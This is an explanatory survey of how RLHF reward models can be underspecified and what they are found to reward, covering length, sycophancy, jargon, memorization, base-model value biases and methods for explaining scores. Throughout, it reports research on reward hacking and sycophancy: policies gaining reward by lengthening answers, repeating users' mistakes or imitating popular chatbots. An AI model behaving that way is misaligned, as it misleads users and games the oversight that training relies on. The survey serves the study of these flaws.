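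Mixtures of the two rules fit equally well. Suppose a model gives *a* points for being correct and *b* points for being longer, both positive. If *a* is larger, the model predicts the same 90 choices as the correctness model, and if *b* is larger, the same 90 as the length model. So accuracy can't distinguish a model that gives length almost no weight from one that gives it nearly as much weight as correctness.

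The Bradley–Terry loss does distinguish them, but not helpfully. A model that uses only correctness or only length can reduce its average loss to about 0.33. A model that rewards both equally can be very confident about the 80 pairs in which the two agree and give even odds on the other 20, so its average loss approaches 0.14. Training would therefore favor rewarding length as much as correctness. A policy could then raise its score as much by lengthening a short answer as by correcting a wrong one, and lengthening is usually easier. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) makes the general point that when a reward is underspecified, the behaviors that get rewarded depend on the data and on the policy's own tendencies.

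### Equal accuracy, different rewards

This general problem is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to a training process that could return many models with about the same accuracy on held-out data, meaning examples of the same kind that the developers kept out of training. If developers check only that accuracy, the choice among those models is in effect arbitrary. The researchers found that changing even the random seed, which sets a network's starting values, could change its behavior on specially designed tests while leaving its held-out accuracy about the same.

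They distinguish this from cases in which a shortcut improves accuracy on the training data. For example, some skin-cancer classifiers relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. Those marks are informative in old photographs but useless before a doctor has looked at the spot. The 100 pairs show both problems, because correctness alone and length alone are equally accurate, and adding length to correctness lowers the loss.

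Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for underspecification in reward models. They pretrained five copies of a language model that differed only in their random seeds, then turned each into five reward models, again with different seeds. The largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4 percent accuracy on held-out summary comparisons, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two reward models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they chose differently more than half the time. Some of these disagreements must reflect near-ties. But reward models from other pretraining runs also scored the chosen responses significantly lower than the model that had picked them, and agreement fell further as a policy was trained against one of the models.

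A learned reward can match its training data and still follow the wrong rule. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a simple grid game, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching and covering a goal block. The network's output closely matched the true reward. They then tested it on game screens they had made by hand. It returned a value close to 1 when the screen had no goal block, although the agent had reached nothing, and close to 0 when there were two, although the agent had just covered one of them. The network had learned to return 1 whenever it detected no goal block, which worked in training because the agent hides the block by standing on it.

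Agents trained on this faulty reward still played well, even in a version of the game with two goals. But the researchers note that the reward would fail badly in a game with an object that deletes the goals, because the agent would learn to seek out that object. These were exact rewards from a simple game, with none of the noise in human judgments.

### From thousands of values to one

In a reward model built on Llama-3 8B, the last hidden state h has 4,096 entries, and the score is w · h. If a change u to the hidden state satisfies w · u = 0, then w · (h + u) = w · h and the score stays the same. The hidden state can change in 4,095 independent directions this way, so two responses can have very different hidden states and get the same score.

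*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a flawed reward as r = αq + (1 − α)s, where q is how acceptable a response really is, s is a spurious feature favored in the preference data, and α sets their relative weights. With α at 0.5, a good response with q = 0.9 and s = 0.1 scores 0.5, and so does a bad one with q = 0.1 and s = 0.9. The paper also constructs an example in which training on such a reward makes the policy's responses less acceptable, even though the reward had looked predictive on the preference data.

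### Can better data separate the rules?

More comparisons can partly distinguish a model that rewards correctness from one that rewards length. Suppose developers add 100 pairs in which the correct response is always the shorter one, and people choose it 90 times. Over all 200 pairs, the correctness model now predicts 180 choices and the length model only 100. This rules out a model that rewards length alone, but not one that values length slightly less than correctness, which also predicts 180. To measure how much length counts by itself, developers would need pairs in which both responses are correct and one is longer. If people chose the longer one half the time, training on those pairs would move the weight on length toward zero.

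Research on robots supports this approach. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a method that first identifies which features earlier data left unsettled. People then compare behaviors that differ in those features, and are told what to look at. In simulations and a user study, this method found the true reward faster than standard questioning. Similarly, for reward models, He and colleagues report that pairs in which the worse response displayed a suspected shortcut improved resistance to reward hacking more than the same number of ordinary pairs.

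Developers can therefore reduce underspecification, but they have to suspect a feature before they can vary it. The robots were moving objects on a tabletop, and the researchers supplied the small set of relevant features. Text has far more features, including headings, tone, hedging and agreement with the user's opinion, and any of them may correlate with quality in the data. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues that more data and larger networks won't remove the problem by themselves, and that developers often need to add knowledge of the task. Even when the extra pairs work, the evidence that length no longer matters comes from comparisons designed to test length, not from the score itself.

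### People can't always give their reasons

Human labelers may be wrong about why they preferred a response. Ziegler and colleagues' labelers may have favored copied sentences because copying was easy to check, yet they might sincerely have said that they were choosing accurate summaries. Asking for reasons would then add plausible justifications to the data, not faithful explanations. It would also be unfair to fault a reward model for lacking faithful explanations that the labelers themselves could not give.

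This is a good reason not to treat written reasons as the truth about a choice, but it doesn't make the reward model's rule any clearer. The network may have learned to predict the labelers' choices from something other than what led to them, as the length model does if the labelers cared about correctness. The model's rule also has a wider effect than one labeler's unnoticed habit, because it affects every score in a training run rather than one person's share of the labels. In OpenAI's summarization work, that meant a million scores.

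### Every step can be inspected

A reward model is an exact function, so anyone with its weights can recompute a score and look at every intermediate value. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) describes the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, knowing how programmers wrote it in code, and knowing how a particular run went on particular hardware and data. A reward model's developers can know the code and the run completely, but they lack an account of how the trained network as a whole gets from a response to a score.

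The number of steps is part of the difficulty. A network with 7 billion parameters performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or about 4 trillion for a response of 300 tokens. Someone checking one operation per second would need more than 100,000 years. Even a complete list of the multiplications would contain no reference to accuracy or length. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) argues more generally that people can run a network without knowing which algorithm it carries out, because the algorithm developed during training and nobody wrote it.

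Still, access to the weights is an advantage. It means there is a definite fact about what caused each score, and researchers can rerun the model with one sentence changed, which they can't do with a labeler who remembers the first version. So the premises show only that explanation takes additional work, such as editing responses or studying the hidden states, not that it is impossible.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand, because explaining opaque ones afterwards perpetuates bad practice. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the label "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. For example, researchers had treated attention weights, which set how much a network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether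 they were faithful.

### Trusting instruments without explanations

*Beyond transparency* (2025) defends computational reliabilism, the view that a person can be entitled to believe an algorithm's output because the algorithm is reliable, without tracing how it produced that output. People similarly trusted microscopes before they understood the optics, and most patients trust a thermometer without knowing how it works. If this view is right, the lack of an explanation is not by itself a reason to distrust a score.

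That seems correct, and it limits what the argument from labels can establish. The argument concerns what people can learn from a score and from accuracy on comparisons, so a reward model could still be both opaque and reliable. But reliability needs separate evidence. Doboszewski and Elder accept opaque methods for making images of black holes only under conditions that include varied training data, a record of possible biases and tests in areas that scientists have already explored by other means. They describe a network that used a single galaxy to estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within 10 percent. It failed on galaxies from a different simulation, and because the network was opaque, researchers could not easily find out why.

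Duede (2022), in *Instruments, Agents, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that new principles entitle scientists to rely on deep learning, which suggests that the comparison with microscopes can't by itself justify relying on reward models. Reward models also differ from thermometers because training on their scores changes the policy, while reading a thermometer doesn't change the weather. The changed policy then writes responses unlike those used to measure the reward model's accuracy. Whether enough testing could make up for this is a separate question from whether the score is its own explanation.

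## What reward models have been found to reward

A reward model's score doesn't show the rule that produced it, but researchers can infer part of the rule by scoring many responses and looking for patterns. Some patterns come from the preference data, where a feature such as length correlates with people's choices. Others come from the language model that developers turned into the reward model, rather than from annotators' preferences.

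### Length and flattery

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that length correlated with people's choices in preference datasets. It also found that rewarding a policy for length alone reproduced most of the measured improvement from RLHF, even though this reward took no account of accuracy. The extra length may have been useful, since a longer answer can cover more.

Another shortcut is sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested the reward model for Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers generated several responses to each prompt and kept the one that scored highest. When they chose from more responses, the ones they kept were more likely to repeat a user's mistake and to praise a text more when the user liked it. A less sycophantic reward model consistently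 picked less sycophantic responses. People also sometimes preferred a convincing sycophantic response to a correct one, so some of the reward model's sycophancy may come from the human preferences it was trained on.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. For example, agreeing with a user who says that the Earth orbits the Sun isn't flattery. A reward model could still learn from such examples to reward agreement in general, even with users who are wrong.

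### Rewriting responses to isolate a shortcut

Longer responses usually differ from shorter ones in other ways too, so a correlation between length and score isn't enough to show that length caused the score. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite responses so that they differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. To add jargon, for example, it changed a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure into one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also make unintended changes, so the team rewrote each altered response again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewrites.

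The team tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a public collection of comparisons. Each feature had 100 pairs of responses, and three people judged each pair. On average, the reward models disagreed with the majority of the human judges on 39.4 percent of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on over 50 percent, which is worse than chance.

A reward model's strong preference for a feature can match people's own. Reward models chose the version with a list 89.5 percent of the time, but people liked lists about as much, and the models' choices differed from theirs on only about 15 percent of those pairs. For sycophancy, reward models chose the flattering version slightly less often than people did, yet their choices differed on 40.6 percent of pairs because the models often favored flattery on different questions than people did. General-purpose language models acting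 as judges chose the flattering version roughly 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

To see where these preferences might come from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one of two responses used a list, annotators had chosen the one with the list 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon the figure was only 54.4 percent, yet the trained models preferred jargon much more strongly than people did. Across all five features, the correlation between having more of the feature and winning was slightly negative for the human judges (−0.12) but positive for a reward model (+0.36).

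The team then trained the models further on pairs in which the rejected response had been rewritten to show more of a feature. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Nearly all of the improvement came from vagueness (down 22.8 points) and jargon (down 17.1). Disagreement fell by only 3.4 points for length, and it rose by about 4 points for sycophancy and 5 for lists, because the models had not over-rewarded either feature before and the new pairs made them under-reward both.

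This shows that preference data can change what a reward model rewards. It doesn't prove that the original imbalances caused the original preferences, since the new pairs would probably have reduced a preference for jargon whatever its cause. The tests also used only single questions in English, and people may notice jargon more when it is the main difference between two responses.

### Before and after training on human choices

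*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied the effect of preference data in another way, by comparing a small open reward model with 435 million parameters before and after training on one set of preference data. The earlier version was trained on three datasets, including OpenAI's summary comparisons. The later version was also trained on Anthropic's 160,800 comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness.

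The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo label every response for 19 features. The dataset was meant to teach two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17 included eloquence, positive tone and sexual content. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to the score when the others stayed the same.

Being harmless lowered a response's score by 0.85 points in the earlier model and raised it by 2.09 points in the later one, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. Training on human choices had therefore taught the model much of what its developers wanted and reduced its reliance on eloquence.

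Even after training on this dataset, the later model scored the rejected response higher in 26 percent of pairs. The table groups the pairs by whether each version agreed with the human labeler's ranking. The last column shows how often GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored the same response as the human, excluding pairs where the labels favored neither.

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the human |
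|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

When both versions of the reward model disagreed with the human, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Some of these pairs are probably mislabeled, and the reward model may have ranked them correctly. The two systems may also share a bias from similar training text. Revel and colleagues note that the two responses in a pair were often hard to tell apart, and GPT-4 Turbo's labels favored neither in 73 percent of cases.

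The researchers also had another language model change the tone of about 1 percent of the responses while keeping their meaning. The reward model's agreement with human rankings fell by 3 percentage points, to 71 percent of pairs. Of the five features they checked, only positive tone had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by a factor of 1.13 if the preferred response became less positive, and by a factor of 1.12 if the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, since a factor of 1.13 would raise a 10 percent chance of switching to about 11 percent.

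### What reward models memorize

A reward model can rank a pair correctly because it has learned a general rule or because it has memorized that pair. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) distinguished the two in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* by training the same model many times on different parts of a dataset.

The researchers used two datasets, PRISM and a balanced English subset of Community Alignment. In PRISM, about 1,400 people from 38 countries talked with chatbots and rated the responses from 1 to 100. Each conversation opened with responses from up to four of 21 language models. In Community Alignment, people chose the best of four responses, all written by the same model. The subset had about 770 users in India and the United States. PRISM provided 57,900 preference pairs, and Community Alignment provided 137,000.

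For each dataset, they drew 25 overlapping subsets and trained a reward model on each. Every pair appeared in 20 subsets and was missing from the other five. They kept all of a user's pairs together, so that a model couldn't learn a person's tastes from one pair and apply them to another that was supposed to be unseen. The measure of memorization for a pair is:

memorization = (average probability of the human's choice when the pair was in training) − (average probability when it was not)

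Suppose someone preferred a one-word answer to three paragraphs. If models trained on this pair give that choice an average probability of 0.90, and models not trained on it give 0.35, the memorization score is the difference, 0.55. A pair with averages of 0.95 and 0.93 scores 0.02, because the models could predict the choice without training on it. A pair with averages of 0.30 and 0.28 also scores 0.02, although the models get the choice wrong whether or not they trained on it. The researchers therefore analyzed both averages as well as the difference.

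Most pairs were easy even when unseen. To find out what distinguished the rest, the team labeled each response for 84 features, including length, emotion, politeness and refusal, and added information that came with the datasets. They then trained a small network to predict the reward models' results from these features, and used SHAP to divide each prediction among them. For pairs seen in training, the features accounted for 56 percent of the variation in results on PRISM and 63 percent on Community Alignment. For unseen pairs, they accounted for 52 percent on PRISM and 38 percent on Community Alignment.

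One finding was that much of the models' memorization was of easy pairs, where a person had strongly preferred one response. Models became very confident about such pairs after training on them, but strong preferences helped much less with unseen pairs. The Bradley–Terry loss makes this likely, because it keeps falling as the preferred response's score rises further above the other's. Verhoeven and colleagues argue that a good reward model would instead learn general rules for obvious cases and memorize the difficult ones.

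For PRISM, the training method may have contributed to this result, because the team used a margin loss based on the user's ratings, which directly encourages confidence about strong preferences. But the pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, where users gave no ratings and the team had to estimate preference strength from prompts that several people had answered.

The reward models also learned facts about how the datasets were made. In PRISM, the feature that best predicted memorization was which of 21 chatbots had written each response. The reward models were not given the chatbots' names, so they must have identified them by style or behavior. Their ranking of the chatbots was similar to the users' own, which is reasonable, since some chatbots do write better responses than others. But when a user preferred a response from a usually unpopular chatbot, the reward models did poorly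 unless they had memorized that pair of responses. A policy trained with such a reward model might score higher by imitating a popular chatbot's phrasing, whether or not its answers improved.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference between these users and others in their English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had memorized a trait of the recruitment process. But almost everyone in the second wave had this level of education, so the data can't separate the effect of how people were recruited from a real difference in their preferences.

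Third, the models applied simple rules too widely. On unseen pairs, they did well when people had preferred a longer or more complex response, or one that complied with a request, and badly when people had preferred a simpler response or a refusal. Training on the exceptions helped with those pairs, but the models still favored length and compliance elsewhere. An algorithm that looked for patterns without using the list of features found something similar in PRISM, where the most heavily memorized pairs were ones in which people had chosen brief responses, some of them a single word.

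Sycophancy had little effect overall. The reward models did worse on unseen pairs in which people preferred a response that accepted the user's framing without question, so they don't seem to have learned a general rule favoring such responses.

These models were all small. The main experiments used a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama and trained only added components, which had about 2 percent as many parameters. The researchers repeated the work with a 3-billion-parameter version and fewer subsets. The results correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same groups of features mattered most on PRISM. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens in models with tens of billions of parameters. The estimates are also noisy because they average over only five models for each unseen pair. The researchers trained for three passes through the data to bring out memorization,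 although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one pass, at 65 percent on PRISM and 72 percent on Community Alignment. Developers who stopped after one pass would probably see less memorization.

### Ranking every one-word answer

Researchers can test for a preference for length or flattery because they already suspect it. To look for preferences nobody had suspected, Christian and colleagues gave their ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in reward models built on Meta's Llama 3 and about 256,000 in those built on Google's Gemma 2.

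The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score, 4.59, to "LOVE", with "wonder", "hope" and "bliss" close behind. The one built on Llama gave its highest score, 3.36, to "freedom", and also ranked "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. Neither answer is wrong, but training with the two models would push a policy toward different ones.

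The lowest scores were more troubling. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, but words for Black people were also near the bottom of its list. On the Llama-based model they went mostly to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" had the second-lowest score, −11.31, below "jihadists" at −11.06.

Christian and colleagues suggest that the reward model learns to penalize words for minority groups because those words often appear in the rejected, harmful responses in preference data. Another of their results fits this explanation. They searched for the lowest-scoring two-token answers and found "Jews" paired with a fragment of code both when the question asked for "the greatest thing ever" and when it asked for "the worst thing ever". A model that had simply learned hostility to the group should have given the word a high score as an answer to the second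 question. The researchers did not trace the scores to particular training examples. If they are right, the low scores reflect a shortcut learned from the preference data, like those above, which annotators need not have intended.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using a website where 12,515 visitors had made 1.8 million choices between things, people and concepts with Wikipedia pages. A reward model and the visitors would agree on which of two random items ranked higher about 65 percent of the time, while two reward models would agree about 78 percent of the time. "Black people" came around 200th in the visitors' ranking of more than 7,000 items, but averaged 6,591st in the models' rankings. The visitors were not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models were not given, but those differences seem unlikely to explain so large a gap.

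Some of the models also gave common words higher scores than rare ones, even after the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. This happened in five of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and eight for the "worst" prompt. The language models they were built from had learned to predict common words, though nobody had asked annotators to reward them.

### Values inherited from the base model

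The "love" and "freedom" models were built on different language models, called base models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether this explained the models' different answers. They used a word list from psychology that separates words about agency, or individual goals (such as "success" and "freedom"), from words about communion, or relationships (such as "family" and "friendship").

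The team again used ten leading open reward models, some built on Llama and some on Gemma. To make sure the result didn't depend on one phrasing, they wrote 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The pattern reversed when it asked for the worst. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect by the usual conventions.

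The difference is relative, since even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring tokens. They averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words. On a second word list, Llama-based models favored words about authority and fairness for positive questions, while Gemma-based models favored words about care, loyalty and sanctity. Those results were less consistent for negative questions.

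The researchers next asked the base models, small versions of Llama and Gemma, the same questions and recorded the probability each gave to the words on the agency and communion list. The same split appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before anyone turned these models into reward models.

The formula for the best policy offers another way to compare two language models. It says how a reward changes a starting model into a finished one, so it can also be solved for the reward that would change one given model into another:

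r(x, y) = β · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + c(x)

Here π₁ is the starting model, π₂ is the finished one, and c(x) is the same for every response to a prompt. If Gemma is π₁ and Llama is π₂, the reward is high for words that Llama is more likely to use than Gemma. The ratio of the two models' probabilities can be very large for junk tokens that neither model would write, so the researchers multiplied the logarithm of the ratio by the average of the two probabilities.

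Suppose Gemma answers "love" 60 percent of the time and Llama 10 percent of the time. The average probability is 0.35 and the logarithm of the ratio of Llama's probability to Gemma's is −1.79, so the weighted score, which is their product, is −0.63. A junk token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a logarithm of 6.9, but its weighted score is practically zero because its average probability is so small.

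With this measure, the reward that would turn the small Gemma model into the small Llama model scored "Freedom" highest and "Love" lower than everything except a formatting mark. The team compared Llama models of 1 to 70 billion parameters with Gemma models of 2 to 27 billion, and "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations. The gap mostly grew with model size, so larger models don't appear to fix the problem.

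The open reward models could still have differed because their developers trained them differently. To test this, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed until about a third of the way through training, and never closed.

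They also trained models on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 and 106,000 comparisons from a different collection. The source of the data made little difference. More data narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, but it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mostly remove it. That is more than OpenAI's early summarization work or HelpSteer2-Preference used.

The team's reward model built on Qwen preferred communion words even more than the Gemma-based one did, and its gap with the other two models remained even after training on 100,000 comparisons, the largest amount they used. A large gap also remained between the Llama and Gemma versions of another developer's reward models, which were trained on more than 630,000 comparisons and belong to the same series as the "love" and "freedom" models. That developer had deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may have preserved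 its preferences too.

The differences probably persist because few comparisons bear on whether freedom matters more than love. When the labels leave a question open, training puts little pressure on the base model's original answer. Eisenstein and colleagues found similar differences between random seeds, but the ones here followed the model family and were predictable.

### Whose opinions the scores match

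Reward models can also favor some groups of people over others. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score each possible answer to multiple-choice questions from US opinion surveys. She turned the scores for each question into percentages, then measured how closely these matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

How well reward models matched people overall varied mainly by model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order. The average correlation between two models' rankings was 0.67, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was highest for income groups, at 0.91, and only 0.05 for citizenship groups. The models best matched people from the American South with less formal education.

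Part of this consistency may come from the method, which converts scores to percentages. The percentages depend on how widely a model's scores are spread, and training on comparisons often doesn't determine that. If two answers score 0.1 and 0, the percentages are about 52 and 48, but if they score 1 and 0, they are about 73 and 27. A model with closely spaced scores will therefore produce nearly even percentages on every question and best match whichever groups are most evenly divided. Several such models would rank the groups similarly even if they gave their highest scores to different answers.

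The results on stereotypes avoid this problem because they depend only on which answer scored highest, and they varied a great deal among the models. One test describes a situation and asks a question that the description may not contain enough information to answer, such as which of two people committed a crime, with "unknown" as one of the possible answers. One reward model never chose "unknown", while another tended to choose it. A model called UltraRM was accurate overall and two other models were not, but all three did worse on questions about disabled people than on those about some other groups. In a different test, UltraRM preferred the stereotyped sentence for every demographic group.

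Elle also tried telling the reward models which group's views to reflect, for example by describing a person from that group in the prompt. This had little effect, and most models matched a group better without the description. She gathered most of her data in the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models might respond differently. The study can't show whether the opinions came from annotators or the base models.

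### From short answers to full responses

One-word tests can cover every possible answer. Because the researchers scored every token, they know which one-token answer each model ranks highest and lowest, and they found problems they had not set out to look for. The tests also allow two reward models to be compared directly, since both score the same word in answer to the same question.

Reward models mostly learn from full responses, so their scores for single words may be unreliable. A word's effect on the score can also depend on context. "Homosexuals" is a strange answer to a question about the greatest thing ever, so a low score for it doesn't show that the model would penalize an accurate article on gay history.

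Some evidence suggests that these patterns extend beyond single words. Christian and colleagues used an automated search to find high-scoring answers several tokens long. Many contained the same kinds of emotional words, but the answers were often barely readable. One high-scoring answer to "What is the best thing ever?" included the phrase "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend". A policy under a KL penalty would be unlikely to write that, so the search is better evidence about the reward model than about the responses it would encourage.

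Neither of the one-word studies trained a policy on the scores to see what it would write. Suppose someone asks whether to move abroad for a job, and one reply emphasizes independence while another, equally good, emphasizes staying close to family. The findings suggest that a Llama-based reward model would score the first reply higher, relative to the second, than a Gemma-based one would. That prediction is reasonable, but testing it would require pairs of full replies that differ in that emphasis and little else.

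## Explaining scores by editing responses and writing out criteria

Anyone who can send text to a reward model and read the score can investigate what it rewards, even without access to its weights. They can edit a response and see how the score changes, or write out criteria and check whether a judge who applies them ranks responses the way the reward model does. These methods aim to explain the scores but don't show that the scores are justified.

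### Edits that reverse a preference

*Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* (Jiang, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) explains why one response outscored another by looking for changes that would have reversed the result. The method uses a preset list of 15 attributes, including helpfulness, harmlessness, clarity and verbosity. For each attribute, GPT-4o picks out the relevant words in the two responses and rewrites the text around them, once to make the higher-scoring response worse and once to make the lower-scoring one better. That gives 30 rewrites per pair. The reward model scores them all, and the researchers note which ones change the winner.

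For a prompt about betting on dog fights, a small open reward model sensibly preferred a response that avoided the question. When GPT-4o rewrote that response to discuss dog fights more openly, its score fell below that of the alternative response. But the score rose when the rewrite was disrespectful to the user or contained incorrect information. Two reward models with 8 billion parameters also favored disrespectful rewrites.

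In another case, two reward models both preferred a response that withheld private information about a phone number. All five of the most damaging rewrites reversed the first model's preference, including one aimed at assertiveness, but only the rewrites aimed at sensitivity and informativeness reversed the second model's. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the second model had a more trustworthy basis for the same choice.

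That may be right, but a reversal also depends on how far apart the scores were originally. Suppose a response scores 2.3 and its rival 0.8. A rewrite that scores 0.7 reverses the preference and one that scores 0.9 doesn't, although the drops are nearly equal. A rewrite that raises the score to 3.0 doesn't reverse it either, so the method puts that rewrite in the same category as the one that scored 0.9. The researchers acknowledge this last problem.

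Counting reversals over many pairs shows what a model is generally sensitive to. On a dataset about harmlessness, one of the three reward models tested was unusually sensitive to rewrites that made a response more harmful. It was also the only one trained on that dataset, which suggests that the method picks up real differences. However, not every comparison has a reversal to find. The method found reversals both by worsening the winner and by improving the loser in 69 percent of comparisons on the harmlessness data, but in only 33 percent on HelpSteer2, where responses are much longer.

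### Why one rewrite is not enough

When rewriting a response, language models often change more than they were told to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) observe in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever else it is changing. If a rewrite makes a response more cheerful and also fixes its spelling, the change in score reflects both edits.

Their method, the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator, deals with this by rewriting twice, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did. The first rewrite removes the feature of interest and the second puts it back. The researchers then compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the original's score.

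To test the method, they needed a feature that shouldn't matter, and chose whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that did. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and a reward model scored its three versions as follows:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Many | −7.6 |
| First rewrite ("Great to see...") | No | None | −5.6 |
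| Second rewrite ("It was great to see...") | Yes | None | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. Comparing the two rewrites correctly shows that it has no effect.

Let *a* be the effect of the feature and *c* the effect of the unintended cleanup. If the review without either would score *s*, the original scores *s* + *a*, the first rewrite scores *s* + *c*, and the second scores *s* + *a* + *c*. Subtracting the first rewrite's score from the original's gives *a* − *c*, which mixes the two effects. Subtracting it from the second rewrite's score gives *a*.

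A second review, without typos, began "My girlfriend once brought around" a film. The rewrites began "An ex-girlfriend" and "My ex-girlfriend", so both contained the same unwanted change and its effect largely canceled. They scored −5.2 and −5.1, a difference of −0.1. Averaged over the two reviews, the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is −0.05 with two rewrites and −1.0 with one.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. First, the unintended changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If GPT-4o adds 50 words whenever it makes a response more helpful and cuts 50 whenever it makes one less helpful, the estimate still mixes the effects of length and helpfulness. Second, the effects must add up. If fixing typos is worth 2 points in a helpful response but only 1 in an unhelpful one, the extra point won't cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that the average is correct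 under these assumptions, given enough responses. As they added more typos to the reviews, the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero while the other estimates got steadily worse.

The correction also matters for real reward models. Comparing the scores of long and short responses gave a much larger estimate of length's effect than RATE did, and the paper suggests that length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. This is compatible with the result in *A Long Way to Go* about rewarding length alone, which concerned what policies gain from writing more rather than how much a reward model values length when everything else stays the same.

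RATE can also test whether an attempt to remove a reward model's biases worked. The company NCSOFT designed a reward model to correct several suspected biases, including one related to length, in an open model called FsfairX. RATE's estimates indicate that the new model improved on length less than it first appeared, and that it may have started to penalize complexity.

The method is affordable, since rewriting each of 25,000 reviews twice costs about $60. But it measures a feature's average effect across many responses rather than explaining a single score, and someone must first choose the feature to test.

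### Training a model to explain scores

With RewardExplainer, nobody has to supply a list of features. He and colleagues train a language model, the explainer, to read two responses and describe in its own words what made one score higher. They call each description a mechanism. An example is "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity." Training has four steps:

1. GPT-4o writes mechanisms for 4,825 training examples, and the explainer learns to imitate them.
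2. The explainer proposes several sets of mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs.
3. Another language model tests each mechanism by adding the behavior to the lower-scoring response and removing it from the higher-scoring one. The reward model scores both edited versions. A mechanism passes if the addition raises the score and the removal lowers it.
4. The explainer trains on mechanisms that passed and mechanisms that didn't, using direct preference optimization, so that it becomes more likely to propose the kind that pass.

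Before making an edit, the language model checks that the behavior distinguishes the two responses and quotes the phrases that show it. The edit then focuses on those phrases. Two language-model judges rated whether the edits changed as little as possible, with average scores above 9 out of 10.

The researchers tested the explainer on 300 new pairs for each of three reward models. The table gives the percentage of mechanisms that passed both tests when the explainer was built on Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

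| Source of explanations | FsfairX | Skywork-V2 1.7B | RM-Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive explanations | 21 | 23 | 19 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 35 | 38 |
| Explainer before step 4 | 32 | 27 | 38 |
| Explainer after step 4 | 48 | 41 | 43 |

The explainer's advantage over its teacher, GPT-4o, came from the reward model's feedback, since the explainer did no better than GPT-4o before step 4. Larger explainers had no consistent advantage. The comparison with contrastive explanations is less informative. GPT-4o chose three attributes for each pair from the preset list, whereas the original method tests all 15 against the reward model, so the low figures may partly reflect GPT-4o's choices.

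About half of the trained explainer's mechanisms still failed, even on FsfairX. An engineer can't tell whether a mechanism failed just by reading it, without running the edits.

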